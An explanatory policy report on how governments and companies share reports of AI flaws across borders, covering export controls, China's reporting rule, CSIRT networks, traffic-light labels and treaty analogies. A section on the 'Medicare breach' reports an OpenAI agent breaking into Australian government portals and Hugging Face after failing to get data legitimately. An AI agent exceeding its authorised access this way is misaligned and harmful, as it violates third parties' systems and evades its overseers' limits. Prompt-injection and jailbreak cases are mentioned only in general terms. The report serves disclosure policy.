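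The exemption covers communication with the people or organisations responsible for fixing a flaw or coordinating the fix. An American finder can therefore send DeepSeek a demonstration attack on its own model. Most jailbreaks probably don't need the exemption, because a persuasive text prompt is hard to classify as intrusion software. The classification is less clear for a tool that generates thousands of prompt injections and takes over the victim's machine.

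The exemption is less helpful for a company on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which exporters need a licence to send even ordinary American technology. Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, has been on it since January 2025. An American developer that wanted to warn Zhipu of a flaw would have to ask its lawyers whether the unpublished details count as technology. It could avoid the problem by publishing them, but then Zhipu would not learn of the flaw before everyone else.

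These lists also reduce reporting in the other direction. Cary and Del Rosso cite an earlier Atlantic Council study, *Dragon Tails*, which found that certain Chinese firms reported significantly fewer vulnerabilities after the United States put them on the list. That drop came before China's rule, so the United States is partly responsible for the loss of Chinese reports. Sanctions are a further obstacle because they can rule out paying a bounty.

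Distrust also discourages cross-border reporting. No American law forbids telling a Chinese developer about a jailbreak of its own chatbot, but an employee who does so has nothing to gain and may have to explain the decision to a congressional committee if something goes wrong.

### A worked example with four jurisdictions

In a hypothetical case, a researcher in Japan finds a flaw in a framework for building AI agents. The flaw lets a web page with hidden instructions make an agent run an attacker's code on the user's machine. An American company maintains the framework and sells it in the EU and China.

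The researcher reports the flaw to the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), which receives such reports in Japan. JPCERT/CC then coordinates with the vendor under IPA's *情報セキュリティ早期警戒パートナーシップガイドライン* (2022). This process has no legal deadline in Japan, because the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry's *ソフトウエア製品等の脆弱性関連情報に関する取扱規程* (2017) only makes recommendations.

JPCERT/CC contacts the company, which confirms the flaw on day 0 and needs 20 days to produce a fix. On day 12 the company learns that criminals are using the flaw.

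| Jurisdiction | Deadline before exploitation | Deadline after exploitation | Who learns of the flaw before the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | None | None | IPA and JPCERT/CC, from the start |
| United States | None | None | Officials only if somebody chooses to tell them |
| European Union | None | 24 hours for a warning and 72 hours for a fuller notice, from day 12 | A national CSIRT and ENISA by day 13, then usually other CSIRTs; affected users |
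| China | Two days, from day 0 | No new one under the 2021 rule | MIIT by day 2, then CNCERT and the police ministry; possibly CNCERT's partners |

Chinese officials know about the flaw 18 days before there is a fix, and European officials know seven days before. The company's own government may never hear of it. If the criminals had not appeared, European officials would not have heard about the flaw before the fix either, but Chinese officials would still have known 18 days ahead.

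The company could shorten China's head start by fixing the flaw faster. That may be realistic for a hosted service. OpenAI fixed a flaw in ChatGPT Agent within one business day, before a two-day filing would have been due. The head start is harder to shorten for a framework, because customers run their own copies and stay exposed until they update.

The company could also report only what the rule requires, which apparently does not include a demonstration attack. A short description of the flaw is much less likely than working attack code to conflict with American law. The US exemption covers people who fix flaws or coordinate the fixing, and it is debatable whether MIIT does either. If it doesn't, sending the ministry the code might require an export licence, and the company could face a Chinese demand for a disclosure that the US restricts.

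The company could also send CISA whatever it sends MIIT. Cary and Del Rosso consider a law requiring this "useless", because the American government can't defend private networks and patches arrive quickly. Their argument seems right for a flaw in one company's product. It is less convincing if rival agent frameworks have the same flaw, because CISA or CERT/CC could warn their makers, who would otherwise know less about their own products than officials in Beijing do. The company can share its reports voluntarily. The Chinese rule doesn't appear to forbid a provider from telling other governments about its own product, although the ban on sending information abroad leaves some doubt for a provider based in China.

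If the researcher lived in China, Chinese law would allow a report to the American company and to the makers of any other frameworks with the flaw, but not to foreign coordinators such as IPA, JPCERT/CC or CERT/CC. If the company ignored the report, the remaining lawful options would be to tell the Chinese government about the flaw, or to ask MIIT and the police ministry to assess and publish it.

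## How governments notify one another

Japanese or Chinese officials who learn of a flaw in an American company's product can tell the US government, but no treaty requires them to. Whether they do depends largely on whether staff in the two countries' cybersecurity offices know and trust each other.

### Response teams and their networks

Most warnings between states go from one national CSIRT to another. An analyst typically sends an encrypted email describing the flaw, the affected products and any attacks so far, and the foreign team decides whom to warn at home. Many teams know one another through the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an association founded in 1990 that also includes companies and universities. Existing members vouch for new ones, so a team in Brazil can tell whether an unfamiliar address in Poland belongs to a response team. FIRST doesn't collect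 flaw reports itself.

Some regions have closer networks. APCERT, in the Asia-Pacific, includes teams from China, Taiwan, Japan and India, which practise together in an annual drill. In the EU, each member state names one CSIRT to coordinate disclosure, and these coordinators must cooperate when a flaw could seriously affect several countries. The Cyber Resilience Act's rule on forwarding reports of exploited flaws seems to be the only arrangement that legally requires states to tell one another about unfixed flaws.

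No national CSIRT seems to have published a case in which it privately told a foreign CSIRT about an unfixed flaw in an AI system. ThaiCERT passed on CNCERT's advice about OpenClaw in 2026, but that advice was already public. In the 2025 jailbreak case, CERT/CC wrote to companies in France and China, not to their governments. Teams rarely publish their correspondence, so private exchanges may well have happened.

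These networks should work well for a flaw in an AI tool that customers install, because the foreign team can tell those customers which version to remove. They are less useful for a jailbreak of a hosted chatbot. A CSIRT in Norway that learns of a jailbreak can do little more than advise Norwegian hospitals to be careful until the developer fixes it.

### Labels that limit onward sharing

Senders usually label warnings using the Traffic Light Protocol, which British officials devised in the early 2000s and FIRST now maintains.

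| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| Red | Only the individuals who receive it |
| Amber+strict | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| Amber | The same people, and clients of the organisation who need to know |
| Green | The recipient's wider professional community, but not the public |
| Clear | Anyone |

Suppose JPCERT/CC tells the Dutch cyber security centre about an unfixed prompt injection flaw in an agent framework, and marks the message amber. The Dutch staff could warn a bank they serve if it uses the framework, but could not post the warning to a mailing list of other response teams. A careful sender would split the message, marking the attack text red and the advice to switch off a risky feature green.

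The labels have no legal force, and a team that ignores one mainly risks losing future warnings. They also can't override a law. If the framework's maker did business in China and received the amber message, it would still have to tell MIIT within two days. The labels restrict only who may read a warning, so an intelligence agency that properly received a red message could use the flaw in an attack without breaking the protocol.

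### Joint advisories and shared practice

Allied agencies often write public advisories together. After the Log4j flaw became public in December 2021, agencies from the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand issued joint instructions for dealing with it. Drafts may contain secrets, but agencies normally publish the finished advisory once the flaw is public, so it helps users more than it helps anyone who has to write a fix. The best-known joint papers on AI give general advice. In November 2023, for instance, agencies from 18 countries endorsed guidelines for developing AI systems securely, which did not disclose a flaw in any particular model.

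Coordinators have also begun to compare their methods. *Establishing a Global Community of Practice on Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure (CVD)* (Tommo and Murphy, 2025) introduced a group that JPCERT/CC and CISA had set up, which was already meeting monthly. The group deals with how supply chains, cultural differences and new laws such as the Cyber Resilience Act complicate cross-border disclosure. There is no public evidence that it has handled a flaw in an AI system, or that members use it to pass on specific flaws at all. It could still help indirectly, because analysts who talk to their foreign counterparts every month will know whom to contact. JPCERT/CC and CISA also worked together on the July 2026 guidance for companies.

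### The network of AI institutes

The national AI institutes have had their own network, originally called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, since 2024. In December 2025, its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made Britain its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. AISI lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

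The new name describes the work fairly well. The members met industry representatives in San Diego that December to discuss automated testing (NIST, 2026), and in July 2026 they published a guide on the subject, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). In a 2025 exercise, some members also tested AI agents together, including for leaks of sensitive information and for hacking ability. They wanted to learn how to run such tests consistently in different countries and languages, not to find flaws for developers to fix.

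Members have announced no procedure for exchanging unfixed flaws through the network, although their staff would understand a jailbreak better than most CSIRTs. Several members have no testing agreement with a large developer, and those that do may have promised to keep its flaws confidential. Their governments' aims also differ somewhat. NIST wrote that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. Two members can still work together more closely than all ten, as UK AISI and CAISI did when they assessed Kimi K3.

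### The OECD, the G7 and the United Nations

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents and hazards. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to harm but hasn't yet. The OECD compiles the monitor from news reports, so it can list a flaw only after somebody has made it public.

*ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT*, an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, describes a flaw that Radware found in ChatGPT and its Deep Research agent and that OpenAI patched in December 2025. According to the entry's AI-written text, thieves had already used the flaw to take data, so the monitor lists it as an incident rather than a hazard. The OECD warns readers not to treat these entries as its official view. A government official would want to confirm the thefts with Radware or OpenAI before acting, because readers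 can easily mistake a news report of a researcher's demonstration for a report of a crime.

The OECD published a common reporting framework in 2025. It has 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory, for describing an incident, such as what harm occurred and which system was involved. If Japan and Canada both used it, their officials could compare cases without converting between two sets of categories. But the framework doesn't provide a channel for sending reports, and it doesn't determine who receives them or how recipients keep them secret.

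In 2023 the G7 countries agreed a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers, known as the Hiroshima process, which encourages developers to share information about incidents. Since 2025 the OECD has published companies' reports on how they follow the code. These reports can show whether a company has a process for handling vulnerabilities, but a company wouldn't disclose an unfixed vulnerability in a public report.

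In 2024 the United Nations opened a directory in which each government can name a diplomat and a technical expert for others to contact about a cyber incident. More than 100 states have joined. Officials could use it to arrange a confidential warning about an AI flaw, though there is no published case of this. The UN also set up a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI in 2025, but neither handles flaw reports.

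### The Medicare breach

In the most revealing recent case, a company had to notify a foreign government. In June 2026 an OpenAI research team asked an internal AI agent to look into public spending on medicine. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct much of what followed. The table also includes the dates when the cyber centre and the public learned of the breach, both taken from Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026).

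| Date in Australia | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and takes public and non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach internally |
| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public |
| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | The agency's staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox |
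| 14 September | They start testing whether the reported weakness is real, and warn the agency's technology executives |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre hears of the case |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the National Cyber Security Coordinator hear |
| 24 September | The Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, tells the public |

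While reviewing billions of old agent runs, OpenAI found that one of its agents had broken into an Australian government portal. It had begun the review after another incident, in which its models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident on 21 July, according to Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*. Three days later the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), which includes the cyber centre, published a notice about it for Australian organisations. At that point the government didn't know about the portal breach, which had happened five weeks earlier.

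The damage seems to have been small. According to OpenAI's email, the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records. But the portal was one of several targets. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported OpenAI's first list of agencies, and by 6 October the company had confirmed that its agents had accessed data in at least five federal and state government websites.

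### Who had to tell Australia?

Apparently nobody had a legal duty to tell Australian officials about the breach. Australian law generally requires the organisation that suffers a break-in to report it, and OpenAI was in the position of the intruder. For example, operators of critical infrastructure report attacks on their own systems, and organisations that hold personal data report serious leaks of it. The EU's AI Act and California's law would not have required a report to Australia either, because the breach caused no harm of the kind they list, and reports under them go to European and Californian officials.

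OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. In Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026), Kwon concedes that it is better to inform people early "even with partial information". In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologizes for both the access and the response. Kwon also agreed that the breach might never have become known without the company's email. That should worry governments more than the delay, because it means they depend on a developer to check its own records and admit to a breach.

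The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also found that the government's procedures worked for malicious attacks but were not designed to recognise something this new, so officials did not consider the wider implications early enough.

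The reviewers recommended that the government consider mandatory AI safety reporting with fixed deadlines, covering misaligned behaviour as well as break-ins by agents. They also wanted it to explore ways to encourage prompt reports of incidents and near misses. One option, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is legal protection for companies that come forward. Australia already limits how officials may use information that companies volunteer about cyber incidents, much as the 2015 sharing law does in the United States. The reviewers also recommended that the government consider making it a crime for a developer not to take reasonable steps to prevent a model's harmful conduct. This could work against prompt reporting, because a company that fears prosecution will want its lawyers to read every warning before it goes out.

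The Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations in November. According to The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026), it plans to make reporting mandatory and create a regulator. It plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting.

A reporting deadline would have removed only part of the delay. The Prime Minister's office learned of the breach about 92 days after it happened. For up to 54 of those days OpenAI didn't know about the breach, for 29 it knew but had not told Australia, and for the last nine the Australian government knew but the Prime Minister's office did not. A duty to report within 72 hours of discovery would have shortened the delay by about 26 days, and better monitoring of agents could have shortened it more.

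### An incident, not a flaw report

The email to Services Australia reported a weakness in the government's website, not a flaw in an AI system. The break-in itself was an incident, but it also showed an AI flaw in the broad sense, since the agent would break into a server when it couldn't get the data legitimately. That tendency is what other governments and developers most needed to hear about, and a notice to one victim about its own server is a poor way to tell them.

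OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations around the world of incidents in which its agents did things nobody intended. If each organisation was told only about its own systems, no government could see the whole pattern from those notices. A shared international record could show it, and would be much less dangerous to keep than a collection of unfixed jailbreaks. Prime Minister Albanese called for global standards after further break-ins at US government websites, according to The Queenslander's *PM boosts calls for global AI response after US hack* (2026). Australia and 21 other countries had already asked for global oversight of AI development in a joint statement at the UN on 21 September. Neither appeal included a design for a notification system.

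The case also shows that the response to a warning depends heavily on where it is sent. OpenAI's email went unread for about a day and a half in an inbox meant for tips from the public, and Services Australia's staff then treated it as a routine vulnerability report. Even a well-drafted treaty would work slowly if warnings went to an inbox that staff checked only once a day.

### Proposals for a standing channel

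At a meeting in Venice in September 2024, scientists including Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao of China issued a consensus statement through the International Dialogues on AI Safety, calling for emergency preparedness agreements between states. National AI safety authorities would agree on incident reporting, model registration, "tripwires" (warning signs that trigger a response) and contingency plans, and an international body would bring the authorities together. The statement is short and leaves open how the authorities would protect a report of an unfixed flaw.

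*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) describes a reporting system within the United States, concerned more with dangerous abilities than with flaws. A developer or tester who found that a model could help design a pathogen, for example, would tell a central coordinator, which would pass important reports to the agencies and companies able to prepare defences. An international version could link several such coordinators. Each would receive reports under its own country's laws and decide what to send abroad, so no single office would hold every report.

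### Nuclear accidents, epidemics and aircraft

People who want an international duty to notify often point to older ones, such as the nuclear duty created in response to Chernobyl. After the reactor exploded in April 1986, Soviet officials said nothing in public for more than two days, until after monitors at a Swedish power plant had detected the fallout. A convention in force by that October requires a state to notify others at once if an accident may send dangerous radiation across a border. The state can notify them directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, and must give the time, place and nature of the accident.

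Reactor accidents are a fairly good comparison for an incident like the Medicare breach, in which one country's technology causes trouble in another, but a poor one for an unfixed flaw. The text of a jailbreak may be all an attacker needs, whereas details of a reactor accident don't help anyone cause the next one. Sweden could also detect radiation without Soviet help, but no instrument there can detect a weakness in a model in California.

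For disease, the International Health Regulations set out who decides what is serious enough to report. A government has 48 hours to assess a worrying event, using four questions:

- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

If at least two answers are yes, the government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours. WHO staff can also follow up rumours and ask a government to confirm them, and they can share information with other governments before it is public.

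A similar test could work for AI flaws. If "users" replaced "public health" in the test, the Inception jailbreak would probably have got one clear yes, for spread, and one doubtful yes, for being unusual. But health ministries usually learn of outbreaks from doctors and laboratories that have to report to them, while in most countries an AI developer can keep a flaw secret. Reporting an outbreak can also hurt the country that reports it. When South Africa promptly announced the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, many countries restricted travel from southern Africa within days, and South African officials complained that their country was being punished for its openness. AI developers might see the June 2026 order against Anthropic as a similar punishment.

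Aviation offers the closest parallel for warning governments about a flaw that affects many countries. When a country first registers a type of aircraft, it informs the country responsible for the design. If engineers later find a dangerous defect, the design country's regulator knows which governments to tell and sends them the safety instructions. The equivalent for AI would be for an agency such as CAISI to keep a list of governments whose hospitals or ministries depend on a given American model, and to warn them when the model has a serious flaw.

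Aviation regulators can notify one another of defects because they certify designs and register every aircraft. Nobody keeps a comparable register for open-weight models. Publicizing a defect in an aircraft also doesn't make it more dangerous, so regulators can send everyone the same notice. Criminals could exploit the details of an AI flaw, so a similar system for AI would need to send a general warning to most governments and the details only to those whose experts could help with a fix.

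### Trusted allies or rivals as well?

A small group of allies is easier to start than a worldwide notification system. Its members already exchange secrets, and none of them has a law like China's, which requires companies to report flaws to the government within two days. If one member leaks, the others can exclude it without disrupting notification worldwide.

But allies can misuse a flaw too. Australia's cyber centre, like Britain's, is part of an intelligence agency. A developer that lets its government share a jailbreak with four allies may be giving it to four more intelligence agencies. Governments that share flaws this way would need a rule against exploiting them, and the traffic light labels don't include one.

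A group limited to allies would also exclude countries that produce important models. Companies around the world use open-weight models from Chinese developers. If a Chinese laboratory discovered a backdoor in one of them, users in Germany would need the warning as much as users in China. They would be less likely to get it if Western governments had made clear that they would never send warnings in return. Politics can also interrupt existing exchanges. FIRST suspended its Russian and Belarusian members in 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, which reduced the risk of helping hostile agencies but also cut off teams that could have passed on warnings.

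Rival governments have agreed to limited forms of notification before. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to exchange technical information about threats to critical systems, and to use their nuclear risk centres, which were already staffed around the clock, to ask about suspicious cyber incidents. The agreement didn't prevent Russian hacking during the 2016 US election, but American officials used the channel that October to warn Moscow about it. Such a channel is useful even when neither side trusts the other, because it lets one government ask whether an attack was deliberate, which may be the most urgent question when an AI agent breaks into a foreign ministry by accident.

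*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) assesses possible joint work by whether it would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner the chance to do harm. It rates shared protocols and ways of verifying claims about AI as relatively suitable. Sharing an unfixed jailbreak would carry at least the last two risks, while agreeing on a format for incident reports would carry little of any of the three.

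The contents of a warning matter more than the number of governments that receive it. A foreign government rarely needs the text of a jailbreak for a hosted model, because only the developer can fix the flaw. It needs to know that the model has a serious problem, which services use the model and what to do until the problem is fixed. Much of that would be safe to send even to a rival. Flaws in open-weight models are harder to handle, because people running copies abroad have to protect those copies themselves and may need details of the flaw to do so. The sender has to weigh the danger of giving those details to a hostile government against the danger to everyone running the model in that country, and may reasonably wait until a fixed version exists.
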